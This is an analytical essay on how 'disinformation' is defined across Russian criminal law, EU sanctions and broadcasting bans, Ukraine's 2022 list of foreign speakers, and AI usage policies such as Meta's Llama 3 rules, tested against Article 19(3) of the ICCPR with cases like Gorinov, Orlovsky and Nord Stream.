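# "Disinformation" as a category in AI content policy: what the censorship disputes over the war in Ukraine show about suppressing dissent

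## Background: the words, the legal standard and where AI rules apply

Disinformation most commonly means false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive or to profit. Governments restrict it by law, and companies that build AI models restrict it through their terms of use and the way their models answer. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide what the word covers, and since 2022 the war in Ukraine has repeatedly led to disputes over this.

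At a council meeting in Moscow's Krasnoselsky district on 15 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, councillor Alexei Gorinov asked how anyone could talk of a children's drawing contest "when we have children dying every day". He also said that Russia was waging a war of aggression. Cyprus Mail (2022) quoted his remarks from a YouTube recording. That July, after a five-day investigation, a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, according to Amnesty International's *Russia* (2022). He was still in a penal colony in September 2026, when Moscow City Court upheld the prosecutors' refusal to reopen his case. Meduza's *Russian political prisoner Alexey Gorinov says he may have been poisoned* (2026) reported that a UN panel had by then found 11 violations in the case and called his imprisonment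 arbitrary.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of language models that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. Users agree not to use the models for "the creation or promotion of disinformation", a term Meta does not define. The ban appears under a heading about intentionally deceiving or misleading others, near fraud and spam. The heading suggests that honest mistakes fall outside the ban, but it does not indicate who decides that a claim is false or what would count as evidence of intent. Breaking Meta's terms does not lead to prison, and Meta, unlike the Russian state, was not restricting speech directed against itself. But a user with an unconfirmed report of a shelling, or an unpopular view of how the war began, could not tell from the text whether Meta would object.

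### The words

Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive. Someone who invents a rumour to frighten the neighbours is spreading disinformation, and a neighbour who believes it and passes it on is spreading misinformation. Krotoszynski, Koltay and Garden (2025), in *Regional Regulatory Approach to Disinformation*, argue that the law should distinguish between the two, because equal penalties would punish citizens who join a public debate in good faith and cannot check what they repeat.

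Beyond that, definitions differ. Irene Khan, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote in 2021 that disinformation has no universally accepted definition, and called the concept "intrinsically political". The United Nations Secretary-General reported much the same a year later, noting that two UN agencies use the word regardless of the speaker's motives. The older term "fake news" no longer appears in most legal documents. Krotoszynski and his co-editors attribute this to Donald Trump, who after 2016 applied it mostly to established media that criticised him.

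Propaganda is communication meant to win people over to a cause or a government. It can be false, selective or entirely accurate, so calling a broadcast propaganda does not show that anything in it is untrue.

Information manipulation is the European Union's term for manipulative behaviour in the information space, often by or for a foreign state. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses the longer name "foreign information manipulation and interference". EEAS's *The threat landscape* describes it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that could harm values, procedures and political processes. The description does not require falsehood, so it covers a foreign agency that pushes an accurate news story through a thousand fake accounts. It can also cover a person with no visible tie to a foreign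 state, because EEAS (2021), the paper that proposed this definition, counted as proxies those whom a foreign actor covertly finances and controls.

A narrative is a storyline or overall message, as opposed to a single statement that one can check. Gorinov's remarks contained both. His statement that children were dying in Ukraine could be checked, while "a war of aggression" described the war as a whole and contradicted the government's name for it, a "special military operation". Dissent is open disagreement with a government's policy or official account. It can overlap with misinformation, because it includes disagreement that later turns out to be mistaken.

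### The test in Article 19(3)

The most widely used legal standard for rules of this kind comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions, with no exceptions, and the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. Its third paragraph lets a state restrict expression on three conditions. *General comment No. 34* (2011) gives the fullest account of these conditions. It sets out how the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, interprets the article.

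Legality means that the law imposing the restriction must be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and may not leave officials with "unfettered discretion". Vague rules do damage even when nobody enforces them. People who cannot tell what the authorities will punish also stay silent about lawful matters, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

Legitimacy means that the restriction must serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Preventing falsehood is not on the list. The Committee also holds that the Covenant does not permit a general ban on erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. A government that wants to suppress a false statement must therefore name the interest the statement endangers. In wartime this is the easiest condition to meet, at least formally,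 since almost any government at war can cite national security.

Necessity is the most important requirement. A restriction must be the least intrusive means of achieving its aim and proportionate to the interest at stake. The state bears the burden of proof and must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". According to the Committee, a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect another, fails this test if the state could protect that language without restricting speech. But the Committee accepted a decision to move a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community into a non-teaching post, because the move protected children of that faith in the school district.

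Suppose a flood has contaminated a town's wells. A rule against knowingly telling residents that a contaminated well is safe has a fair chance of meeting the legal standard, because people can understand it, it protects public health, and the lie could directly cause illness. The town would still have to explain why posting warnings at the wells was not enough. A rule against "false information about the flood" would have less chance. It would cover a resident whose early estimate of the death toll proved too high and another who says the mayor ignored the forecasts, and neither could have known in advance whether they were breaking it.

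Some remarks the Committee made in 2011 bear directly on the disputes over Ukraine. It wrote that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions "such as the army", which is hard to reconcile with Russia's restrictions on speech about the war. It also wrote that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content and that generic bans on sites are incompatible with Article 19. This raises a difficulty for the EU, because its measures cover the whole output of the outlets on its list.

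The Covenant binds states, in every branch and at every level of government, but not companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies' only responsibility is to respect human rights, which means avoiding infringing them and dealing with the harm they are involved in. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, nevertheless assessed the policies of eight AI developers against Article 19, treating a public and detailed written policy as the company's equivalent of a law. Google, Anthropic and Meta have all said that they want to align with international human rights law, so at least those three were assessed against a standard they chose themselves.

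Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how far the legal standards apply to chatbots, and that a conversation with a chatbot is private and goes back and forth, unlike a post on a social network. A company may also shape its own product, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor's, whereas a Russian citizen cannot choose a different criminal code. But companies are not always independent of the state. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese developers in the comparison, work under strict state control of what their models may produce.

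### Four places where a developer can apply a category

A developer can act at four points to keep disinformation out of a chatbot, and the word "disinformation" is used differently at each. A user might, for example, ask for a social media post arguing that Ukraine is to blame for the war. The post would be lawful in most countries, but many people would call it disinformation.

**Training data.** A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever a prediction is off. A training data filter removes documents before training begins. If the developer had filtered out every Russian outlet that makes the case against Ukraine, the training data would contain that case mainly in articles rebutting it. A post making the case might then come out thin or garbled, and the user couldn't tell why from the answer.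 Outsiders can rarely check for such filtering, since none of the eight developers that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined had meaningfully disclosed its training data.

Developers teach a model to decline certain requests after its general training. They refine it on smaller, selected sets of examples and score its answers so that the preferred kind becomes more likely. A refusal can be a plain "I can't help with that" or an answer that goes against the request, such as a post blaming Russia instead. Human raters often supply the scores, and developers seldom publish the raters' instructions. A rater's sense of what counts as disinformation may therefore matter more than any published definition.

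**Filters on inputs and outputs** are separate programs around the model. An input filter checks the user's request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Simple filters look for particular words, while others are small models that sort text into categories. A developer can tighten or loosen a filter in an afternoon without retraining anything, so filters are the natural tool for responding to complaints from a government or a newspaper.

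A **usage policy** is the public set of rules in which a developer lists what people may not do with its models. Developers usually punish violations by closing the user's account. In a September 2026 policy for developers who build on its AI glasses, Meta threatens action "up to and including account disablement". A usage policy can cover conduct that filters don't detect. For example, a model may write a post about Ukraine, and the developer may still close the user's account after learning that the user published it under 500 invented names.

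Under most definitions, whether a statement is disinformation depends on what the speaker knows and intends. A data filter works only from the document, and refusals and output filters work from little more than the conversation. Only someone enforcing a usage policy can look at what the user did afterwards, and that becomes harder when people download a model and run it themselves, as they can with Llama 3. Meta then has no account to close, and users can leave out any filter they dislike, so the only limits that remain are those the developer trained into the model.

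### The dispute since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within about a week both the EU and Russia had acted. On 1 March the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, banned broadcasts by several language editions of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. By 2025 the bans covered 32 outlets, according to *Defending Democracy*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI that supports the bans. RT France challenged the bans in the EU's courts and lost. The International Press Institute and the European Federation of Journalists criticised them as a curb on free speech.

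Meanwhile, the Russian parliament made spreading "knowingly false information" about the military a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). By the time Gorinov was sentenced that July, the authorities had investigated more than 60 criminal cases under the new article. He was the first Russian known to have gone to prison under it. He was later convicted of "justifying terrorism" in conversations with fellow inmates, which his lawyer estimated added about a year to his time in prison (ABC News, *Jailed Kremlin critic convicted again and handed new prison term*).

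The EU has also sanctioned individuals. From 2014 it put a few prominent Russian propagandists on its sanctions lists, under measures it adopted over Ukraine. In October 2024 the Council created a separate set of sanctions, which EU law calls "restrictive measures", against those it holds responsible for Russian destabilisation abroad, including information manipulation. The Council, rather than a criminal court, imposes these measures as a matter of foreign policy. During 2025 it listed several people, some of them EU citizens, whom it accuses of spreading Russian propaganda and who describe themselves as independent journalists or analysts.

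The EU's older ban on RT was also still causing disputes. In April 2025 the Swiss weekly *Die Weltwoche* published a word-for-word translation of an RT article about the Russian war crimes in Bucha, and the text disappeared from its site within hours. Switzerland had never adopted the ban, but the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* argued that the magazine had breached it because it addresses German speakers everywhere and has a German web address. That October, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues published their comparison of AI developers and reported that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all prohibited disinformation or misinformation without defining it.

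Russian courts have kept handing down long sentences. In August 2026 a judge in the Pskov region gave the opposition politician Lev Shlosberg 11 years and one month for "discrediting" the military and spreading "fake news" about it, according to The Moscow Times' *Judge Sentences Lev Shlosberg to 11 Years in Prison for Anti-War Statements* (2026). In November a Moscow court tried the journalist Andrei Soldatov, who has long covered the Russian security services, in absentia and sentenced him to 10 years for "false information" about the army, according to Meduza's *Longtime chronicler of Russia’s security services, journalist Andrei Soldatov* (2026).

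## What a definition of disinformation has to settle

The usual starting point in Europe is the definition in *Tackling online disinformation* (2018), from the European Commission, the EU's executive. It defines disinformation as "verifiably false or misleading information" that someone creates and spreads either to make money or to deceive people deliberately, and that "may cause public harm". This definition has three elements: falsity or misleadingness, motive, and possible public harm. Officials and researchers who later applied the label to the war in Ukraine often also relied on who the speaker was and which narrative the statement served, neither of which is in the definition. A remark can be a crime, a ground for sanctions or ordinary politics, depending on which of these five elements a rule requires.

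### Where the 2018 definition came from

The Commission adapted its wording from a High-Level Expert Group it set up in January 2018, whose 39 members came from universities, newsrooms, online platforms and fact-checking organisations. The European Commission published the group's report, *A multi-dimensional approach to disinformation* (2018), under its own name, but the views in it are only the group's. The report defines disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information designed and promoted "to intentionally cause public harm or for profit".

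About six weeks after receiving the report, the Commission published its own version with two important changes. It added "verifiably", which narrows the category to claims that someone can check. It also required only an intention to deceive and a chance of harm, where the experts had required an intention to cause harm. An activist who invents a massacre to get more aid to the victims of real ones, for example, means the public no harm and earns nothing, so the experts' wording leaves her out, but the Commission's could include her.

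The experts and the Commission did not write their definition to punish anyone. The group advised against "any form of censorship either public or private". It recommended media literacy lessons, more openness from platforms and a voluntary code of practice, and it left out speech that was already illegal, such as defamation and incitement to violence. A loose definition does little damage when it leads only to a lesson on checking sources, but it matters much more when people can lose access to a bank account or go to prison because of it.

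EU law does not define disinformation. According to *The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation*, the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, mentions the word only in its preamble. But the code of practice on disinformation gained legal weight in July 2025, when it became a benchmark for whether platforms comply with the Act. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europe and Disinformation*, an account from the Commission's side, calls the 2018 definition "balanced" and "recognised by everyone in Europe", though people who recognise a definition can still disagree about how it applies in nearly every case.

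### False or misleading

Some claims about a war are simple to state and, in principle, to check, such as whether a missile hit a station and whose missile it was. Investigators can compare satellite images, fragments, hospital records and witness accounts, and a court or a competent fact-checker can weigh them. In practice, the army that holds the ground often controls the evidence too. When it does, a definition of disinformation that covers only "verifiably" false claims should exclude the claim until someone independent can examine the evidence.

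It is harder to prove that coverage is misleading than that it is false. Suppose a broadcaster accurately reports every Ukrainian shell that lands in occupied Donetsk but no Russian shell that lands in Kharkiv. To prove the coverage misleading, a critic would have to show what viewers came to believe from it, perhaps that only Ukraine shells cities, and that this belief is false. That would require a record of everything the broadcaster aired and preferably a survey of its audience. But every editor selects what to report, and a judge who dislikes a broadcaster's politics will probably be quicker to find its selection misleading than one who shares them. The Commission's wording leaves unclear whether "verifiably" applies to "misleading". If it doesn't, the definition doesn't require verification in the cases where a judge's politics are most likely to affect the decision.

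A forecast is neither true nor false when someone makes it. An economist who said in 2022 that sanctions wouldn't stop the war could have lied about her figures or about what she expected, and either lie would have been false when she told it. Whether her forecast later came true doesn't affect whether she deceived anyone.

Judgements about who is to blame for the war usually combine factual claims with a view of how much each cause mattered. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer told the British magazine UnHerd that Russia invaded because the United States and its allies were determined to make Ukraine "a Western bulwark on Russia's border". He added that the public record holds no evidence that Vladimir Putin was bent on conquering Ukraine. His opponents can test the claim about the record by producing speeches and essays. They can't test in the same way how much weight NATO's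 conduct deserves next to Putin's decision to invade, and historians who have read the same documents may still disagree about it. So a definition that requires a claim to be verifiably false doesn't cover the judgement about blame, however unfair to Ukraine that judgement may be. Without that requirement, a rule could cover Mearsheimer's whole argument. It could also cover true statements, as the EU's category of information manipulation already can.

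### Nord Stream: a disputed claim four years on

On 26 September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Several Western countries initially blamed Russia, and Russia accused American and British intelligence and NATO, according to the Associated Press's *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026).

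German authorities have since linked the Nord Stream attack to Ukraine instead. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice kept a former Ukrainian officer, Serhii K., in custody (BGH, *StB 60/25*, 2025). According to Militarnyi's *German Court Says Ukraine Linked to Nord Stream Explosions*, the judges found "with a high degree of probability" that a foreign state had ordered the attack, and their wording indicated Ukraine. Prosecutors charged him on 30 June 2026 (European Pravda, *Germany*, 2026). Two days later they said he had acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*, 2026).

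None of this is a verdict, since a German court can hold a suspect on strong suspicion, which is less than proof. Serhii K. denies the charges, and Ukraine's prosecutor general denies that the country was involved (Taha, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*, 2026). The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. Later that month, the court refused a defence request to end it (ABC News, *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial*, 2026). In mid-November it was still hearing witnesses about the route of the yacht that the attackers allegedly used (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Nordstream-Prozess*, 2026).

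Someone who wrote in October 2022 that Ukrainians had blown up the Nord Stream pipelines would have contradicted both Moscow and several Western governments. A careful fact-checker would have called the claim unproven, but a moderator who treated the Western governments' initial view as the truth would have called it false and deleted it. German prosecutors now defend that account in court. If the prosecutors are right, both Russia and the Western governments that blamed it were wrong about who was responsible.

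A definition that requires falsity therefore has to judge a statement on the evidence available when the speaker made it, and distinguish "unproven" from "false". It also needs a way to reverse decisions, since the Hamburg judges may yet acquit. Even a claim that turns out to be true can be supported by deception. Someone who forged a document in 2022 to prove Ukraine's guilt was deceiving people, whatever the court decides.

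### Intent or profit

Proof of intent to deceive usually comes from outside the statement. It can be a payment record, a set of instructions, a private message in which the speaker admits the truth, or a retouched photograph on the speaker's computer. Repeating a claim after acknowledging a correction is weaker evidence. A court can order people to hand over private records, but a fact-checker usually can't, and a content moderator often has only the post and the account's history. They are then tempted to infer intent from the falsehood, reasoning that an educated speaker must have known the claim was wrong. Doing so removes intent as a separate requirement of the rule.

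Krotoszynski and colleagues raise a different objection, that it is inherently problematic to limit speech because of the speaker's intent rather than only because of the speech's effect. Their objection has some force, since a rumour spread sincerely can cause the same panic as an invented one. But a rule that ignored intent would also cover the honest errors that the Commission deliberately excluded. For example, a reporter might publish a death toll from a hospital's first list, then find out the next morning that the list counted some victims twice. Nearly all early reporting from a battlefield carries the risk of such errors.

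Satire is also a test case for intent. A satirist who invents a general's declaration of victory knowingly and deliberately spreads a falsehood but doesn't want readers to believe it, and the Commission explicitly exempts satire and parody. Krotoszynski and colleagues point out that people can also publish satire in bad faith, distorting the facts with much the same effect as disinformation. Someone who crops out a satirical magazine's logo and reposts the text as news does mean to deceive, even though the words are the same. A judgement about intent therefore applies to one person's act of publishing, and nobody can safely extend it to every copy of the text.

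The profit alternative removes much of the difficulty of proof. Read literally, the Commission's "or" means that a false story published to sell advertising can count as disinformation even if the website owner doesn't know it is false. This helps against sites that will publish anything people click on, but it also covers every commercial newspaper that gets a story wrong, and only the exemption for reporting errors protects the newspaper. The EU's code of practice, as Krotoszynski and colleagues quote it, adds "political gain". Almost everyone who speaks in an election campaign seeks political gain, so a candidate who sincerely repeats a wrong statistic could meet this requirement.

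### Public harm

The Commission's definition requires only that the information "may" cause public harm, which it defines as threats to "democratic political and policy-making processes" and to public goods such as health, the environment or security. For health, experts can sometimes find evidence of harm, for instance by counting the people who drank from a contaminated well after reading that it was safe. Even there, "may cause" is a far weaker test than the direct and immediate connection that the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to show.

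It is hard to say what would count as evidence of harm to policy-making, because people argue about policy in order to change it. *Disinformation about Ukraine in Europe* (2025), a study by the Ukrainian research and fact-checking organisation VoxUkraine, discusses European experts and bloggers who often argue that supporting Ukraine is a "mistake". VoxUkraine comments, "Whether intentional or not, this activity could disrupt international aid". It may well be right about the effect, but an opponent of military aid who persuades enough voters will also reduce military aid, by ordinary democratic means. If that counts as the harm, and intent doesn't matter, then only the requirement of falsity separates disinformation from a successful argument, and no one can verify the claim that a policy is a mistake.

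A rule that didn't require harm would cover every lie, including a politician's lie about having read a novel. Krotoszynski and colleagues explain that European free speech doctrine generally rules out a ban this broad, even on deliberate lies. Legislators have instead prohibited particular kinds of falsehood. Defamation laws protect reputations, consumer law covers misleading advertisements, and most EU countries punish denial of the Nazis' crimes against humanity. Some also punish "scaremongering", or spreading false information that disturbs public order. That offence comes closest to a general law on disinformation and has several of the same problems.

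### Who is speaking

The Commission's definition applies to a pensioner and a state broadcaster alike, though there are decent reasons to treat them differently. Krotoszynski and colleagues regard disinformation from governments and public bodies as the most dangerous form and accept stronger measures against it, such as the EU's 2022 broadcasting bans. In *Proxy Voices*, Melnyk (2026) studied foreign media figures who often present themselves as independent journalists or commentators. He argues that Russian media use them to show that Russia has international support. If such a commentator secretly takes Russian money, the audience is misled about the commentator's independence, and that matters even when every sentence in the broadcast is true.

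Investigators can also prove hidden payment with contracts or bank transfers, and a court or financial regulator could judge it without taking a view on NATO. But intelligence services hold much of this evidence and seldom publish it, so other people usually look instead at whether an outlet's messages resemble Russian ones. VoxUkraine, for example, describes a network of local outlets that promote messages "in line with Russian ones" and adds that nobody has proven the outlets are connected to Russia.

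Appearing on Russian television is somewhat better evidence than resemblance, because it takes some cooperation. Being quoted there is worse evidence, because Russian television can quote people without their cooperation. If a German MP attacks her government's energy policy, a Moscow talk show may air the clip that evening, and she can't prevent it. A rule that relies on the speaker alone also catches harmless output, such as football results on a state channel.

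### From statements to narratives

A propaganda campaign seldom depends on a single false claim. It tells the same story through many small items, some invented, some distorted and some accurate, and by the time a fact-checker has refuted one, the campaign has moved on. The European Commission's expert group noted in 2018 that disinformation often blends fabricated information with facts. Analysts therefore began to sort items by the story they support, which is a sensible way to study a campaign.

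People can easily go from labelling a narrative to judging individual speakers without noticing. An analyst finds several false items that support one conclusion, for example that NATO provoked the war, and labels the conclusion a "disinformation narrative". Someone else then applies the label to a new article with the same conclusion, without checking its claims. But false arguments for a conclusion don't make the conclusion false. People have told lies in support of nearly every position in every war, including Ukraine's right to defend itself.

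The OECD's *Disinformation and Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* applies the term "disinformation narratives" to different kinds of claim, including conspiracy theories about bioweapons laboratories and the insistence that Crimea had "always been Russian". The claim about Crimea is literally false, because the Russian Empire annexed the peninsula only in 1783. But most people who make it mean that Crimea ought to belong to Russia, which historical evidence cannot refute.

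The same merging affects statistics. *How Russian propaganda juggles its narratives in different European countries*, by Riaboshtan, Pivtorak and colleagues, uses social media posts that researchers from 11 countries collected in July 2022. It reports 1,529 unique messages "containing disinformation or promoting Russian propaganda narratives". The total doesn't show how many of the messages contained anything false, but the heading over the country figures refers only to "messages with disinformation".

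### The Ukrainian list of July 2022

That same month, on 14 July 2022, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation applied the method to named people by publishing a list of foreign politicians, academics and commentators. The Center is part of the National Security and Defence Council, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had created it the year before. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the list was titled "Speakers promoting narratives consonant with Russian propaganda" and had more than 75 entries, apparently taken from the actual or proposed speakers at a conference of the Schiller Institute, a German think tank. In September, UnHerd (2022) reported that the list had disappeared from the Center's website without explanation, so the details come mostly from people who saw it that summer.

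The Center recorded the opinions it objected to next to each name. Mearsheimer's were that "NATO has been in Ukraine since 2014" and that "NATO provoked Putin". The military strategist Edward Luttwak had suggested referendums in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and Sam Pitroda, a former adviser to two Indian prime ministers, had said that the "world should negotiate with Putin". The list also included the US senator Rand Paul, the former congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard, the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the French politician Marine Le Pen.

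Andrii Shapovalov, the Center's acting head, explained the criteria in a letter to UnHerd. A person qualified if they systematically repeated, over a long time, narratives that resonate with Russian propaganda, and if Kremlin media actively used that person. None of the criteria concerns falsity, intent or harm.

The letter also set out eight narratives, which mixed factual claims with judgements. Someone who doubted an economic policy could therefore end up on the same list, under the same heading, as someone who denied a massacre. One narrative was that the events in Bucha, where Russian troops killed civilians, "are fake", which is a false and cruel claim. Whether Ukraine hosted NATO bases can also be checked. But another narrative was that sanctions were not working. At the time, as UnHerd pointed out, a columnist in *The Guardian* was calling sanctions counterproductive and *The Economist*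 wrote that their knockout blow "has not materialised". The claims that NATO was fighting a proxy war and that the West had provoked Putin are judgements about causes and blame.

Some of those named had made more questionable claims. Gabbard and Greenwald had endorsed the theory that there were dozens of US-funded biolabs in Ukraine, according to The Week's *Ukraine accuses Tulsi Gabbard and Rand Paul of promoting 'Russian propaganda'*. Even here, the exact claim matters, because saying that Washington paid for laboratories is different from saying that the laboratories made weapons. Anyone who labels both claims "the biolabs narrative" can do so without checking which one the speaker made.

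The Center counted a fifth of the people on the list as condemning Russia's aggression but wanting Ukraine to negotiate and opposing sending it weapons. The figure comes from a Facebook text by the Center that the peace researcher Jan Oberg (2022) quoted on his website in *Jan Oberg and others are “information terrorists” and suspected “military criminals”*. Oberg was on the list and is scathing about it, but the quoted sentence is hard to read in any other way. That would be about 15 people whose recorded offence was dissent from a policy of arming Ukraine. Luttwak supported arming Ukraine. He told UnHerd that he had lobbied NATO defence ministers to send more weapons and had only said that it was a fantasy to think Russia could be "squarely defeated".

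Mearsheimer replied that his critics smear him because they can't beat his arguments, and Greenwald called the list "standard McCarthyite idiocy". Clare Daly, then an Irish member of the European Parliament, called it "a mirror image of the repressive behaviour we rightfully criticise in Russia", as JOE (2022) reported. Her comparison goes too far, because the list stated no penalty for anyone, while Russia was sending people to prison. Friendlier critics were more persuasive. Andrew Bacevich, the president of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, praised Ukraine's government in general but called the Center itself "a serious misstep" in the institute's *Disinformation Board List Misserves Ukraine’s Democratic Aspirations*.

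Ukraine had reason to make such a list, since it was under attack and Russia was using foreign voices to weaken support for it. Shapovalov wrote that the list was meant first of all for Ukrainian citizens, who might reasonably want to know which Western experts Russian television often quotes. If the Center had published only who was quoted, with clips and dates, readers could have checked the evidence and drawn their own conclusions.

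Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelenskyy, defended a much broader definition in ThePrint's *The 3 Indians on Ukraine’s blacklist are not Kremlin stooges*. He said that the information "may be true" and that people could spread Russian propaganda "consciously or unconsciously". He nevertheless called these people "unconditional agents of Russian influence" and said that Ukraine imposed sanctions on them and sought sanctions against them abroad. Podolyak thus explicitly dropped falsity and intent as requirements. Kapil Komireddi, the columnist who interviewed him, was not hostile to Ukraine and had helped write a message for its First Lady. He called the three Indians' views "pedestrian—not propagandistic" and warned that the blacklist would turn foreign opinion against Ukraine.

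The Center has since taken part in a list with clearer targets. In March 2026, it and Ukraine's military intelligence service added five Russian bloggers, war correspondents and public figures to a database of "Kremlin Mouthpieces", according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War & Sanctions* (2026). Both accuse the five of involvement in Russian campaigns to justify the war, an allegation about conduct that doesn't depend on resemblance alone.

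### The five elements in four sets of rules

EU sanctions also take narrative into account. In a 2026 entry, the Council of the EU accuses Alexandra Jost, a Russian influencer, of "disseminating disinformation" and, in the same sentence, of supporting Russia's territorial claims about Ukraine. Only the first accusation implies that she said something false. Russian law does require a statement to be false, but in practice courts treat contradicting the official account as proof that it is. Meta's policy for Llama 3 prohibits disinformation without defining it, which is fairly typical among AI developers.

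| Element | European Commission, 2018 | Russian law on false information about the army | EU sanctions for information manipulation | AI usage policy (Meta, Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading | Required, and "verifiably" so | Required on paper; the official account serves as the measure | Not required | Implied by an undefined word |
| Intent or profit | Required: deceit or economic gain | "Knowingly", on paper | Intentional manipulation, as the EEAS describes it; no criminal court tests it | Implied by a heading about intentional deception |
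| Public harm | "May cause" is enough | No separate proof needed for the basic offence | A threat to values or political processes is enough | Not mentioned |
| Speaker | Anyone | Anyone | Central: a role in Russian destabilisation abroad | Any user |
| Narrative | Irrelevant; labelled partisan commentary is exempt | Not in the text, but decisive when courts defend the official account | Not a formal test, but the Council cites it | Not mentioned |

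## Russia: contradicting the official account as a crime

On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, reminded news organisations that they had to use official sources for information about the "special military operation". Its reason, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), was that "only Russian official information sources have reliable and up-to-date information".

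Two days later the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, whose editor had shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, received a request to take down his editorial against the war. The stated reason was that the editorial was untrue because it contradicted the Defence Ministry. The ministry had said that troops of the Donetsk and Luhansk "People's Republics" were conducting the operation with Russian support, and that strikes were hitting only military infrastructure. Officials were therefore already judging truth by the ministry's statements before anyone could go to prison for contradicting them. On 4 March, within a single working day, parliament passed the new offences, which carried prison terms, and the president signed them.

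### False information and "discrediting"

Law No. 32-FZ of that date added three articles to the Criminal Code. Two of them, 207.3 and 280.3, concern the armed forces, and the third punishes calls for foreign sanctions against Russia. Article 207.3 covers the public spreading of "knowingly false information, presented as reliable reports" about the use of the armed forces. As written, this is fairly narrow, because a prosecutor has to show that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it was false but presented it as reliable.

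The penalties depend heavily on motive. Under the text in force in late March 2022, reproduced in the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention's *Opinion No. 78/2022 concerning Alexey Gorinov (Russian Federation)* (2023), the basic offence carried a maximum of three years in prison. The term rose to between five and ten years if the speaker used an official position, acted in a group or acted from "political hatred", and to between ten and fifteen if the act had grave consequences. Political hatred is easy to allege against a critic of the government. In Gorinov's case, the investigators described it as a "dismissive, unfriendly, hostile and aggressive attitude" towards the authorities, so his opposition to the government helped to increase his sentence.

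Parliament has since widened the law. On 25 March 2022 it extended the law to cover false information about the work of Russian state bodies abroad. In March 2023 it extended Articles 207.3 and 280.3 to cover statements about volunteer units fighting alongside the army, and raised the maximum sentence for the basic false-information offence to five years.

Article 280.3 punishes "discrediting" the armed forces. It works together with Article 20.3.3, an administrative offence that parliament created on the same day. A first act of discrediting brings a fine of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles for an ordinary person. Doing it again within a year is a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to Political Prisoners Memorial, a project that documents political prosecutions in Russia.

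The law punishes "public actions aimed at discrediting" the use of the armed forces, whether or not they involve a false statement, or any statement at all. Courts fined one woman for holding a sign with a white dove and the words "I stand for peace". They fined a man for a row of asterisks on his car window, because the layout matched the letters of the Russian phrase for "No to war". Police twice arrested another man for jogging in a hoodie with a Ukrainian flag on it. Courts also interpreted "public" broadly, convicting a woman whose spouse had reported her for sharing anti-war material within the family.

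The media organisations that complained to the European Court said that the Justice Ministry issued guidelines in June 2022 on how to tell the two offences apart. Under these guidelines, asserting facts counted as spreading fakes, and voicing a negative opinion counted as discrediting. A critic of the war who sticks to opinions to avoid spreading fakes can therefore still be guilty of discrediting.

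### From a post to a conviction

The case of Igor Orlovsky, a social media user from Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, shows how courts interpret the requirements of Article 207.3. The Supreme Court of Russia rejected his final appeal in November 2024 and explained its reasoning in some detail in its *Кассационное определение* (2024).

Orlovsky had posted on his public page on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in March and April 2022. He wrote that Russian forces had attacked and occupied Ukraine, were destroying its cities and killing civilians, including in Bucha, and were taking Ukrainian children away. Investigators recorded the posts and sent them to experts in linguistics and psychology.

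The experts reported that the posts contained assertions of fact about the armed forces, along with "linguistic and psychological signs" that the author wanted readers to believe them. They did not examine what had happened in Bucha. Orlovsky's lawyer objected that the experts had admitted they had no criteria for telling an ordinary factual assertion from one with such signs, but the Supreme Court upheld the reports.

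The trial court relied on official sources in the case file to establish that the posts were false. The defence tried to submit a report by the UN human rights office and another by the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine. The trial and appeal courts refused to admit either, and the Supreme Court found their reasons adequate.

Orlovsky said that he had believed what he wrote, had copied the text from other users and hadn't known the official information. The courts answered that the authorities had made that information publicly available. They said that a Russian citizen of his age and education must have understood that he was spreading falsehoods. He had also carried on after other users told him his claims had been refuted and warned him he could be prosecuted.

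Those warnings would be reasonable evidence of intent if they had given him proof. But if the refutation is only the army's denial, the argument is circular, because someone who reads the denial and honestly disbelieves it counts as having known the truth. The courts gave Orlovsky five and a half years for these posts and seven and a half in total, because he was also convicted for a post about the Soviet Union's role in the Second World War and for public calls to terrorism and extremism.

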